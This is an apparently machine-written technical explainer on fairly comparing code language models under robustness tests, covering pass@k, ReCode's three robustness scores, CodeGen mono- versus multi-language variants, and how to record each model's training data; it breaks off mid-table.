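# Comparing Code Language Models Fairly under Robustness Tests

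## Code models, their training variants and what a robustness test measures

A code model is a language model trained wholly or partly on source code and used to write or complete programs. Like any language model, it takes some text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the opening line of a function and a sentence about what the function should do, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the program is complete.

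People usually compare code models by their parameters and training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training tokens measure how much text the model processed during training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model closely related to the one in GitHub's Copilot. Versions of Codex had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, using 159 GB of Python files from public GitHub repositories.

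A robustness test edits the prompt without changing what it asks for, then checks whether the model still produces a correct program. Such an edit, called a perturbation, might be a typo, a renamed variable or a reformatted line. Robustness matters because programmers mistype things and disagree about naming, so a tool that works for only one phrasing of a task is of little use to them. Comparing two models is harder than testing one, because the two nearly always differ in several ways and people usually want to credit the result to just one of them.

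### Grading a program

There are many ways to write a correct program, so comparing a generated program word by word with a reference solution works poorly. Chen and colleagues tried this with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. It is better to run the program on unit tests. Each test calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author specified. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem.

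There is a complication. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. One could generate exactly k programs and look, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n for each problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

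pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, are all wrong.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. For k = 1 the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain no working program, so the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)² avoids counting pairs but gives 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. If the model fails a second problem on all five tries, that problem scores 0, and pass@2 over the two problems is the average, 0.35.

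Pass@k depends heavily on k. One 16-billion-parameter model solves 29% of a standard problem set at k = 1 and 75% at k = 100. Robustness studies often avoid the randomness of sampling by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This produces one program per prompt, so pass@1 is the share of problems solved. On unedited prompts, that share is the nominal score.

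Two problem sets dominate this literature. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, so solving one more problem raises a model's score by 0.6 percentage points. Each prompt gives the function's opening line and a docstring, a plain-English description placed inside the function. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers wrote its 974 short Python tasks, which have three tests each and a median reference solution of five lines.

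MBPP scores are not directly comparable when they come from different sets of problems. Austin and colleagues kept 500 problems for testing. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, used all 974 for their robustness tests. MBPP+, a later version with more thorough tests, has 378.

MBPP also gave an early hint that wording matters. Austin and colleagues noticed that some tasks were vague or had odd function signatures, so they edited a subset by hand. On 100 problems found in both the original and edited sets, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79%. The gain can't be attributed to wording alone, because the editing also changed function signatures and tests.

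Both benchmarks are old and now easy for the best models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) lists top single-model scores of 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multi-language version of HumanEval, and 86.2% on MBPP. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, treats HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as useful only for linking new results to older work. HumanEval and MBPP still matter here because the main studies of one-language and multi-language training rely on them or their translations.

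### A small edit that breaks a program

The best-known robustness benchmark for code generation is ReCode, which applies more than 30 kinds of edit to HumanEval and MBPP. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, give this example from MBPP. The original prompt begins:

```
def remove_lowercase(str1):
    """Write a function to remove lowercase substrings from a given string.
```

Three worked examples follow. In one of them, "PYTHon" has to become "PYTH". CodeGen-16B-mono, a model from the software company Salesforce, completes the function like this:

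```
return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])
```

This keeps the capital letters, and it passes. The perturbed prompt is the same except that the function is now `removeLowercase`, both in the opening line and in the examples. The model now writes:

```
str2 = str1.lower()
return str2
```

That turns "PYTHon" into "python", which is nearly the opposite of the task described in the prompt. The description is unchanged, and the three examples still show the right outputs. Only the naming style is different, and programmers commonly use both styles.

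(The passing program isn't really right either. It deletes digits and spaces along with the lowercase letters, and none of the three examples contains a digit or a space. "Correct" in these studies always means "passed the tests".)

ReCode's edits fall into four groups, which change the docstring, the function's name, the layout of the code, or its syntax. Docstring edits include typos, synonyms, and translation into German and back, while a syntax edit might turn a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. Layout and syntax edits need some code to work on, so ReCode adds half of the reference solution to the prompt for these groups. This makes the task easier even before the code is edited. CodeGen-2B-mono solves 23.2% of HumanEval from the ordinary prompts and 40.2% with half the solution supplied, so each kind of edit needs its own nominal (unperturbed) score as a baseline.

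Many of the edits are random, and a model might solve a problem despite one typo but fail with another. Wang and colleagues therefore make five versions of each prompt for each kind of edit. Under their strictest score, Robust Pass, a problem counts as solved only if the model solves every version.

All this assumes that the edits preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues showed each of 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts to five annotators, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved for 90% of the pairs. When a model fails on one of the remaining prompts, the failure may be due to the prompt rather than the model.

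A failure can also have a mundane cause. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level edits to HumanEval made scores collapse almost completely, because models copied the garbled words into their code, which then wouldn't run. Some edits even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 cases in which changing the prompt corrected a wrong answer from Qwen-7B. In 14 of them, the change worked because new variable names kept the model from repeating a familiar but wrong solution. So a robustness test measures how much a model's success depends on features of the prompt that shouldn't matter, but finding out why takes further work.

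Only some newer models have overcome the problem, and scores on unmodified programs don't always show which. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), Spiess, Devanbu and Barr asked models to predict the output of short Python programs, which is a different task from writing code. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs. When the variables were renamed, GPT-5.2 fell to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4%.

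### Families, variants and confounds

Developers tend to release models in families. A model family is a set of models that share an architecture (the design of the network) and a training recipe but differ in size or training stage. Training variants are members of a family that have the same architecture but differ in training data or stage.

CodeGen is the most important model family for this subject. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes models in four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, each trained in three steps. Each step after the first started from the previous step's weights, which is called continued pretraining.

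| Variant | Starting point | Data added at this step | HumanEval pass@1, 2.7B | HumanEval pass@1, 16.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | from scratch | mostly English text, about 8% code | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-NL | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | 14.5% | 18.3% |
| CodeGen-Mono | CodeGen-Multi | Python | 23.7% | 29.3% |

CodeGen-Multi is a multi-language model, meaning a code model trained on several programming languages together. CodeGen-Mono is a mono-language model, meaning one whose last or only code training was on a single language. Such a model may have been trained on other languages earlier. CodeGen-Mono, for example, was trained on all the data used for CodeGen-Multi, and then on a large amount of Python.

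Suppose CodeGen-Mono is more robust than CodeGen-Multi on Python prompts. Specialising in one language may have made it more robust. Processing more Python may also have been enough, in which case a multi-language model trained on the same amount of Python would have done equally well. Or longer training may help, whatever the language. The extra Python and the extra training are confounds: differences between two models, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Even a carefully measured robustness score can't separate these explanations.

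Comparisons between model families have even more confounds. Wang and colleagues compared three models of about 6 billion parameters on HumanEval prompts with edited docstrings. The Robust Pass score was 10.4% for CodeGen-6B-mono, 6.7% for InCoder (from Facebook's AI researchers) and 3.7% for GPT-J (from the research group EleutherAI). They suggest that CodeGen may do better because its training data were more diverse. That explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, because the three families may also differ in architecture, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and leave for future work.

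Contamination occurs when benchmark problems or their solutions end up in the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub was already full of solutions to existing problems, but that protection was bound to weaken once HumanEval was public. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with open training corpora and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which includes HumanEval and MBPP among its 20 benchmarks, describes the problem as worsening sharply and reaching even base models, which have had only general pretraining. Contamination also confounds robustness tests. A model that has memorised a problem will have an inflated nominal score, and if renaming a function is enough to disrupt its recall, it will look more fragile than an equally able model that was not trained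 on the problem.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Whether any of this matters depends on what the comparison is for.

A software team that only wants to choose between released models can ignore confounds. If one model handles the team's own kind of prompt better than another, the team should use it, whether the cause is training data, architecture or luck. The right evidence is a test of the models as users will get them, on the same prompts, with tasks and programming languages like those of the intended work. Spiess and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, reasoning that developers rarely change them, which is the right choice for this purpose. The result may not hold for the next version of either model or for another programming language.

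Released models are poorly suited to showing whether the mix of programming languages in the training data caused a difference in robustness. That requires models that share an architecture, a size and a training procedure and differ only in the languages of their data. Researchers usually have to train such models for the purpose. Even then, a single-language model and a multi-language model cannot match on both total training tokens and tokens per language. Suppose a Python-only model and a model trained equally on three languages each process 90 billion tokens. The three-language model is trained on only 30 billion tokens of Python. Raising that to 90 billion for each language would triple its total training. A study therefore has to say which quantity it held fixed.

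To test whether architecture caused a difference, one has to vary the design while keeping the data and training budget the same. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this kind of controlled comparison, although it varied the form of the input text rather than the architecture. It compared 7-billion-parameter models with the same underlying network and about the same amount of training computation. One took ordinary tokens as input and another took raw bytes, each roughly one character. On ReCode's version of HumanEval, the token model had the better nominal score, 32.9% against 26.2%, but the byte model had the better Robust Pass, 18.7% against 14.9%. Because so much else was equal, it is fairly safe to attribute the reversal to the form of the input. However, a token covers 3.7 bytes on average, so with equal computation the token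 model was trained on far more source code.

Published results conflict on whether code models trained on one programming language are more robust than those trained on several. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) trained models for this comparison in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* and found the multi-language ones more robust on average. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested released models, including CodeGen-2B-mono and CodeGen-2B-multi, and concluded that the mono-language one was more robust.

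## Robustness scores and how the choice of score changes the ranking

Differences in training data or scoring may explain why Athiwaratkun and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues. There are several ways to turn passes and failures into a robustness score, and they often rank the same models differently. Three of the most widely used scores come from ReCode, whose results for nine models show how much the ranking depends on the score.

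### Three scores from one set of programs

Take a benchmark with N problems. Each problem has an original prompt and s perturbed versions, and the model writes one program per prompt by greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues define three scores:

Robust Pass = (problems solved on every perturbed version) / N

Robust Drop = (nominal score − Robust Pass) / nominal score

Robust Relative = (losses + gains) / N

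A loss is a problem that the model solves from the original prompt but fails on at least one perturbed version. A gain is a problem that it fails from the original prompt but solves on at least one perturbed version. Wang and colleagues include gains because a model that solves a problem only after someone edits the prompt is arguably unstable too. Higher is better for Robust Pass, and lower is better for the other two scores.

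Suppose a model is tested on ten problems with five versions each, and it solves four problems from the original prompts. It solves all five versions of two of those, but misses at least one version of each of the other two. It also solves one version of a problem it originally failed. Robust Pass is 20%, Robust Drop is 50%, and Robust Relative is 30%, counting two losses and one gain.

The scores also work when the model writes n programs per prompt by random sampling. Robust Pass then uses the pass@k formula, but replaces c, the number of programs that pass, with a stricter count r. The programs for each version of the prompt are numbered from 1 to n, and r is the number of positions i at which the i-th program is correct for all s versions. Robust Drop compares this score with ordinary pass@k. Robust Relative applies the pass@k formula once to the positions lost and once to the positions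 gained, and adds the results.

When a model's answers are sampled, Robust Drop can mistake ordinary randomness for fragility. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a certain problem, whichever version it gets, so the edits make no difference. Its chance of solving five versions out of five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so its Robust Drop on this problem is 94%. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this, because their main results use greedy decoding and their sampling experiments use only one version of each edit.

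Those experiments also show that Robust Drop hardly changes with k, because pass@k and Robust Pass rise together. Robust Relative rises with k, because more programs mean more chances for an outcome to change, so one model's Robust Relative at k = 1 is not comparable with another's at k = 10. The number of programs sampled per prompt has a smaller effect. For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, increasing it from 1 to 100 changed Robust Drop by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the kind of edit.

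### How strict the worst case is

ReCode uses s = 5. Its edits are random and don't depend on the model's answers, so "worst case" means the worst of five random draws. Searching for the most damaging edit would probably lower the score further. Wang and colleagues tried values of s from 1 to 10 on CodeGen-16B-mono and found that the drops grew and then began to level off. They chose five because the computation needed for testing rises in proportion to s. A Robust Pass score from a study with one version per edit will tend to be higher than one from ReCode, even for the same model.

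Wang and colleagues then combine all the edits in a category, which makes the test much stricter. Seven of the ten kinds of docstring edit are random and have five versions each. The other three (translation into German and back, past tense and future tense) always give the same result, so each has one version. That makes 38 perturbed prompts per problem, and a problem counts towards the model's docstring score only if the model solves all of them.

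CodeGen-6B-mono, for example, solves 43 of HumanEval's 164 problems from the original prompts. It still solves 24 under the most damaging single docstring edit, which adds or deletes spaces, but only 17 problems are solved under all ten edits when each is applied separately. Calculated from the same programs, the model's Robust Drop is 27% when averaged over the ten individual edits and 60% for the category as a whole.

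When a score combines several edits, one edit can also largely determine the result for the whole category. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax edits, but on HumanEval nearly all of that sensitivity comes from inserting dead code, meaning a loop or condition that never runs. For CodeGen-6B-mono, dead code alone gives a Robust Drop of 71%, while the other five syntax edits give between 4% and 19%. For six of the nine models, the Robust Pass for the syntax category equals the Robust Pass for dead code alone. In one failure they show, the inserted loop contained a `return` statement and came at the end of the prompt. CodeGen-16B-mono added only a blank line, perhaps because the function now looked finished.

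### Three models and three different winners

Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-mono and CodeGen-multi with about 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters, InCoder with about 1 and 6 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The 6B models let us compare families at roughly equal size. In the table, "CodeGen" means CodeGen-6B-mono, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and edit | Robust Pass: CodeGen | InCoder | GPT-J | Robust Drop: CodeGen | InCoder | GPT-J |
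|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, docstring | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 60.5 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| HumanEval, function name | 14.6 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval, syntax | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 70.6 | 75.5 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval, layout | 27.4 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| MBPP, docstring | 14.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 59.4 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
| MBPP, function name | 25.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
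| MBPP, syntax | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MBPP, layout | 28.9 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 46.1 | 55.3 | 54.4 |

CodeGen has the best Robust Pass in every row. It also has the worst Robust Relative in every row, though the table omits that score. On Robust Drop, the results are mixed for HumanEval, but CodeGen does best throughout MBPP.

It helps to turn the percentages back into problems. These are the counts for docstring edits on HumanEval:

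| Model | Solved from original prompts | Solved on all perturbed prompts | Net loss | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 43 | 17 | 26 | 10.4% | 60.5% | 27.4% |
| InCoder-6B | 25 | 11 | 14 | 6.7% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 20 | 6 | 14 | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

A different model ranks first on each score: CodeGen on Robust Pass, InCoder on Robust Drop, and GPT-J on Robust Relative.

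InCoder and GPT-J both have a net loss of 14 problems. GPT-J's Robust Drop is worse only because it started with 20 problems and InCoder with 25. With so few problems, each one changes Robust Drop a lot, by 5 percentage points for GPT-J and 2.3 for CodeGen. If GPT-J had solved every version of three more problems, its Robust Drop would have been 55%, moving it from last place to first.

Liu and colleagues' results contain an even starker case. They changed the naming style of functions in HumanEval and tested models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and CodeLlama-7B. Each of these two solved four fewer problems after the change. Llama 3 fell from 95 to 91, a Robust Drop of 4%, and CodeLlama fell from 9 to 5, a Robust Drop of 44%. Both had a Robust Relative of 2.4%. CodeLlama's loss of four problems out of nine may well be a bad sign, but nine problems are too few to tell.

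Robust Relative has a different weakness, which is that it can make a weak model look stable. GPT-J looks stable on HumanEval docstrings largely because it fails most problems however they are worded. A model can't lose problems it never solved, so losses can add at most 12.2 points to GPT-J's score. Weak models don't gain many problems either. GPT-J failed 144 problems that it could have gained, but its outcome changed on only 18 problems, at least 14 of which were losses. It therefore gained at most four, while CodeGen gained up to 19.

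A model that fails everything would have a perfect Robust Relative of zero, and its Robust Drop would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Someone looking only at Robust Relative might take this for an excellent result, but the model's Robust Pass would also be zero, which is the worst possible score and would reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues encountered a similar case with CodeT5, which they left out of their comparison because every score was zero and they judged the results invalid.

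Wang and colleagues conclude that CodeGen has the better Robust Pass at 6B but does worse on Robust Drop and Robust Relative, and they suggest that it may rely on spurious features of the data. CodeGen does do worse on Robust Relative, but that is also the score that rises most easily with ability. It does worse on Robust Drop only on part of HumanEval. On MBPP, CodeGen-6B-mono and CodeGen-6B-multi both have a lower Robust Drop than InCoder and GPT-J in all four categories. For docstring changes, the drop is 59% for CodeGen-mono, compared with 85% for InCoder and 90% for GPT-J. So the tables give little support to the idea that CodeGen loses a larger share of its successes than the other families do.

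### Drops below zero

Robust Drop can be negative, because Robust Pass also counts problems that the model failed from the original prompt but solved on every perturbed version. Robust Drop is therefore not the share of solved problems that a model loses. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give its range as 0 to 1, and *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a close variant in the same way.

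When Wang and colleagues put HumanEval docstrings into the past tense, CodeGen-2B-mono went from 38 solved problems to 41. It gained four and lost one, so its Robust Drop was −7.9%. On MBPP, GPT-J solved 171 problems with half the solution supplied, and 206 when random swaps reversed comparisons in that code (turning `a<b` into `b>a`, for example). Its Robust Drop was −20%, even though a problem counted towards the 206 only if GPT-J solved all five randomly altered versions.

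The most extreme case is CodeLlama-7B in Liu and colleagues' HumanEval tests. It solved 31 problems when the supplied half-solution was indented with spaces and 92 when it was indented with tabs. Its Robust Drop of −197% suggests a large improvement, while its Robust Relative of 42% suggests poor robustness. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to CodeLlama's sensitivity to tabs and spaces. Since a cosmetic change nearly tripled the model's score, something about the original prompts was probably holding it back, which casts doubt on every other drop calculated from that baseline.

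Values like this also distort averages. CodeLlama's Robust Drops for the four character-level edits in that test were 33%, 44%, −197% and 0%. Their mean is −30%, which suggests that the edits help. Liu and colleagues report the median, 17%, which is more sensible but hides the strange −197% result.

One fix is to count the original prompt as one of the versions the model must solve. Robust Pass could then never exceed the nominal score, and Robust Drop would be a proportion between 0 and 1. The gains would need a separate count.

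### Mono against multi

The same difficulties affect the comparison between CodeGen-mono and CodeGen-multi. These are the results for docstring edits, in percent:

| Benchmark and size | Nominal: mono | multi | Robust Pass: mono | multi | Robust Drop: mono | multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 2B | 23.2 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval, 6B | 26.2 | 19.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
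| HumanEval, 16B | 30.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| MBPP, 2B | 31.7 | 19.1 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 57.0 | 73.7 |
| MBPP, 6B | 36.1 | 22.1 | 14.7 | 4.2 | 59.4 | 80.9 |
| MBPP, 16B | 40.7 | 24.1 | 16.3 | 4.5 | 59.9 | 81.3 |

The mono model always has the higher Robust Pass, but at 16B on HumanEval the multi model has the smaller Robust Drop. The mono model goes from 50 solved problems to 21, and the multi model goes from 32 to 16. A user who needs working programs would still prefer the mono model, which solves five more problems under every edit. A researcher who wants the model that the edits disturb less would pick the multi model.

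ReCode has 24 such pairs, from three sizes, four categories of edit and two benchmarks. Mono does better on Robust Pass in all 24. It does better on Robust Drop in 19, and all five exceptions are on HumanEval. Multi does better on Robust Relative in 21. Someone could therefore use these tables to argue that multi-language models are clearly more robust by reporting only Robust Relative, or argue the reverse by reporting only Robust Pass.

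A little algebra helps to separate the effects. By definition,

Robust Pass = nominal score × (1 − Robust Drop)

so a lead in Robust Pass can come from solving more problems to begin with, from keeping more of them, or from both. On HumanEval docstrings at 16B, the mono model's Robust Pass is 1.3 times the multi model's. Its nominal score is 1.6 times as high, but the share that it keeps is only 0.84 times as high. The whole lead comes from its nominal score. On MBPP the ratio is 3.6, made up of 1.7 from the nominal score and 2.1 from the share kept. There the mono model really does hold up better, though its extra Python training remains a confound.

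Liu and colleagues rank models by Robust Pass first, then by Robust Drop when the Robust Pass scores are similar, and by Robust Relative last, so a model with a much higher nominal score will nearly always win. However, their Robust Drops on HumanEval also favour CodeGen-2B-mono over CodeGen-2B-multi, with medians of 1.5% against 9.6% for character-level edits to code and 5.9% against 17.4% for word-level ones.

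Those medians are far smaller than ReCode's category scores for CodeGen-2B-mono on HumanEval, where edits to function names, syntax and layout give Robust Drops of 39%, 73% and 33%. The model and most of the edits are the same. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues take the median over separate edits, while Wang and colleagues require the model to stay correct under all of them. Liu and colleagues also describe s as a random seed, which they set to 5, whereas in ReCode s is the number of versions.

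Most of their MBPP figures for the CodeGen pair match ReCode's to the last digit, so they add little independent evidence. In four rows (tab indentation, split lines and two kinds of added blank line), the figures instead match ReCode's HumanEval results, which suggests that those rows ended up in the wrong table.

### Whether bigger models are more robust

Wang and colleagues report that larger models have a better Robust Pass but a worse Robust Relative, and they warn that larger models may be overfitting. Averaging ReCode's results over the four categories and both benchmarks gives the following percentages:

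| Model | Nominal | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 35.0 | 17.0 | 50.0 | 29.3 |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 41.9 | 17.4 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 45.8 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 22.7 | 8.6 | 61.9 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 27.8 | 10.3 | 62.3 | 28.2 |
| CodeGen-16B-multi | 30.1 | 11.9 | 58.8 | 29.8 |
| InCoder-1B | 16.0 | 4.6 | 70.2 | 19.5 |
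| InCoder-6B | 24.2 | 8.4 | 63.6 | 26.7 |

Both trends exist, but they are less interesting when measured by Robust Drop. CodeGen-16B-mono loses about the same share of its successes as the 2B version, and has a better Robust Pass because it solves more problems in the first place. CodeGen-multi improves slightly with size, and only InCoder improves a lot.

On HumanEval docstrings, the 6B version of CodeGen-mono solves five more problems than the 2B version from the original prompts, but it solves only 17 under every edit, while the 2B version solves 20.

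The warning about overfitting is weaker than it looks, because gains account for much of the rise in Robust Relative. On the same docstring test, the outcome changed on 34 problems for CodeGen-2B-mono and on 58 for CodeGen-16B-mono. At least 18 and 29 of these changes, respectively, must be losses, which leaves up to 16 gains for the smaller model and up to 29 for the larger one. A gain means the model could write a correct program but didn't from the original prompt. This inconsistency may be worth fixing, but it also shows that the model is more capable than its nominal score suggests. A larger model with more problems at the edge of its ability would produce this pattern without overfitting.

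Comparisons between benchmarks also depend on the score. Wang and colleagues call MBPP the harder robustness test, and its average Robust Drop is higher in all four categories. But for edits to function names, its average Robust Pass is also higher, 14.2% against 11.3%, because the models solve more MBPP problems before the edits.

### Choosing a score for the question

For a team choosing between released models, Robust Pass is the most useful of the three scores, because a working program is useful regardless of why the model got it right. If the team chose by Robust Relative on HumanEval docstrings, it would pick GPT-J, which solves fewer than half as many problems as CodeGen-6B-mono. But Robust Pass may be stricter than the team needs. Most users type one version of a prompt, not 38, so the average pass rate over perturbed prompts is closer to what they will experience. The worst case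 matters more when many people will phrase the same request differently and the tool has to work for all of them.

A study of the mix of programming languages in the training data needs a score that separates sensitivity from ability. Robust Drop is the natural choice, but the study should report it beside the nominal score and the number of problems used to compute it. Ideally the models would have similar nominal scores. If the nominal scores are equal, Robust Pass and Robust Drop give the same ranking.

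When the nominal scores differ, Robust Drop compares the models on different problems. The stronger model has probably solved some harder problems, which it may be more likely to fail when the prompts change. Restricting the comparison to problems both models solve from the original prompts would reduce this difference, but it requires results for each problem, not just totals.

Studies of architecture need the same precautions. The evidence is clearest when the model with the lower nominal score has the higher Robust Pass, since greater ability can't explain that. Zheng and colleagues' byte model had a lower nominal score than their token model but a higher Robust Pass, with a Robust Drop of 29% against 55%.

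Robust Relative is best used only for questions about consistency, such as whether changing a prompt template will alter a model's results. Even then, it is better to list losses and gains separately, because ten losses and ten gains are a different result from twenty losses.

All three scores also work well for comparing a model with a later version of itself. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CodeGen models on perturbed code, which raised their average Robust Pass from 14.8% to 21.7% and cut their Robust Drop on syntax edits from 95% to 55%. A model's Robust Drop can therefore depend heavily on whether its training included similar edits.

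Recent studies have not settled on one score. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses ReCode's worst-case Robust Pass for a system that translates C into Rust. Liu and colleagues use all three scores. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* reports pass@1 and a score called Relative Degradation, which it calculates as

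(original pass@k − perturbed pass@k) / original pass@k

Relative Degradation looks like Robust Drop and has the same abbreviation, RD. But it uses the ordinary pass rate on perturbed prompts, while Robust Drop uses the worst-case rate, which is the share of problems solved on every version. With several versions per problem, the ordinary rate is never lower than the worst-case rate and is usually higher, so Relative Degradation is usually smaller than Robust Drop for the same programs.

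*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found an average decline of 14.1% under perturbation. This figure isn't comparable with ReCode's docstring drops of 47% to 76% on HumanEval, because *TREAT* asked models to predict a program's output and measured ordinary accuracy, without requiring correct answers under every edit. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't show that models became several times more robust. Newer models may well be more robust than CodeGen, but showing this would require testing them on the same tasks, with the same edits and score.

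## Finding out what each released model was trained on

A model's name is an unreliable guide to its training data. About two fifths of the tokens in CodeGen-Mono's two code stages came from languages other than Python, although its name suggests it was trained only on Python.

CodeGen-Mono beats CodeGen-Multi on Robust Pass in all 24 of ReCode's comparisons. To judge whether one-language training is the reason, one has to know what data each model processed, in what order and how many times. Developers often publish enough to work this out, though rarely in one place.

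### A record to fill in for each model

The table lists what to find out about each model before testing it. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and its parameters change slightly, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

| Item | Where to look | What to do if it is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Model card, training section of the paper | Don't assume that two models in a family are parent and child |
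| Datasets | Data section of the paper | Write "unknown" |
| Tokens per language | Data tables, often in an appendix | Multiply total training tokens by the language's share of the data |
| Passes over the data | Data tables | Divide training tokens by the size of the dataset |
| Steps and batch size | Table of training settings | Use total training tokens, if the developer gives them |
| Learning rate | Table of training settings | Write "unknown" |
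| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Files released with the model | Run some sample code through the model's interface, if it reports token counts |
| Objective (predicting the next token, or also filling gaps) | Paper or model card | Look for gap-filling markers in the vocabulary, which suggest such training but don't prove it |
| Cut-off date of the data | Data section of the paper | Use the release date as the latest possible date |
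| Later tuning | Model card | Treat "instruct" and "chat" models as tuned |

The first thing to check is which weights a model started from, because good starting weights can save a great deal of training. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of code models that Meta built from its general-purpose Llama 2. Meta also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture from scratch on the same code-heavy data. At the end of training, that model's prediction error was only as low as Code Llama's had been about halfway through, after 240 billion fewer tokens.

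Model cards, the short descriptions that developers post with a model's files, usually include the lineage, but many of the amounts are left to the paper. For example, the card for Salesforce's *CodeGen (CodeGen-NL 16B)* lists the training dataset and notes that parts of it are code, but doesn't include the proportion.

A card can also mislead a quick reader. The one for Salesforce's *CodeGen-Mono 16B* lists 71.7 billion tokens of Python as the training data, but that is the size of the dataset, which the model went through about four times. Its language exposure (the number of tokens it processed in a language, counting repeats) was therefore about 300 billion tokens of Python in that stage alone.

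The exact version of the files is also worth recording. The repository for Salesforce's *codegen-2B-mono* includes a later correction to the setting that identifies the end-of-text token. Generation software uses this token to decide when to stop, so two studies of this model could get different programs if one used the files from before the correction.

Outside databases are useful for cross-checking if their entries describe the right model. For example, the "CodeGen" entry in the European Open Source AI Index covers CodeGen2.5, a later family with different training data.

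Token counts from different families aren't quite comparable, because their tokenizers split text differently. CodeGen's Python data works out to about 3.3 bytes per token and Code Llama's to about 3.9, so a billion tokens of Python is about 20% more text for Code Llama. Counts are comparable within a family that shares a tokenizer.

Some cells will stay empty, and marking them "unknown" is better than guessing. These gaps limit what the comparison can show. If nobody outside the company knows how much Python a model was trained on, outside researchers can't rule out Python exposure as the reason for its robustness.

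### CodeGen's training in numbers

Nijkamp and colleagues published nearly every item in the record for CodeGen. For CodeGen-NL they used the Pile, a public collection that comes to about 355 billion tokens of natural language and 32 billion of code. For CodeGen-Multi they added 119.2 billion tokens in six languages:

| Language | Tokens in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Java | 35.4 billion |
| C++ | 25.5 billion |
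| C | 19.7 billion |
| Python | 19.3 billion |
| JavaScript | 9.7 billion |
| Go | 9.6 billion |

The dataset for the Mono stage was the 71.7 billion tokens of Python.

These are dataset sizes, so the next job is to find out how much of each dataset the models processed. At 2.7 billion parameters (the size that Salesforce released as "2B"), each code stage ran for 150,000 steps with batches of about 1 million tokens, or 150 billion tokens per stage. If the batches drew on the six languages in proportion to their size, then

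Python processed by Multi = 150 billion × 19.3 / 119.2 ≈ 24 billion tokens

Python processed by Mono = 24 billion + 150 billion ≈ 174 billion tokens

The number of steps was the same at every size, but the batches were not. The same sum gives these totals, in billions of tokens:

| Size | Tokens per code stage | Python in Multi | Python in Mono | Passes over the Multi data | Passes over the Mono data |
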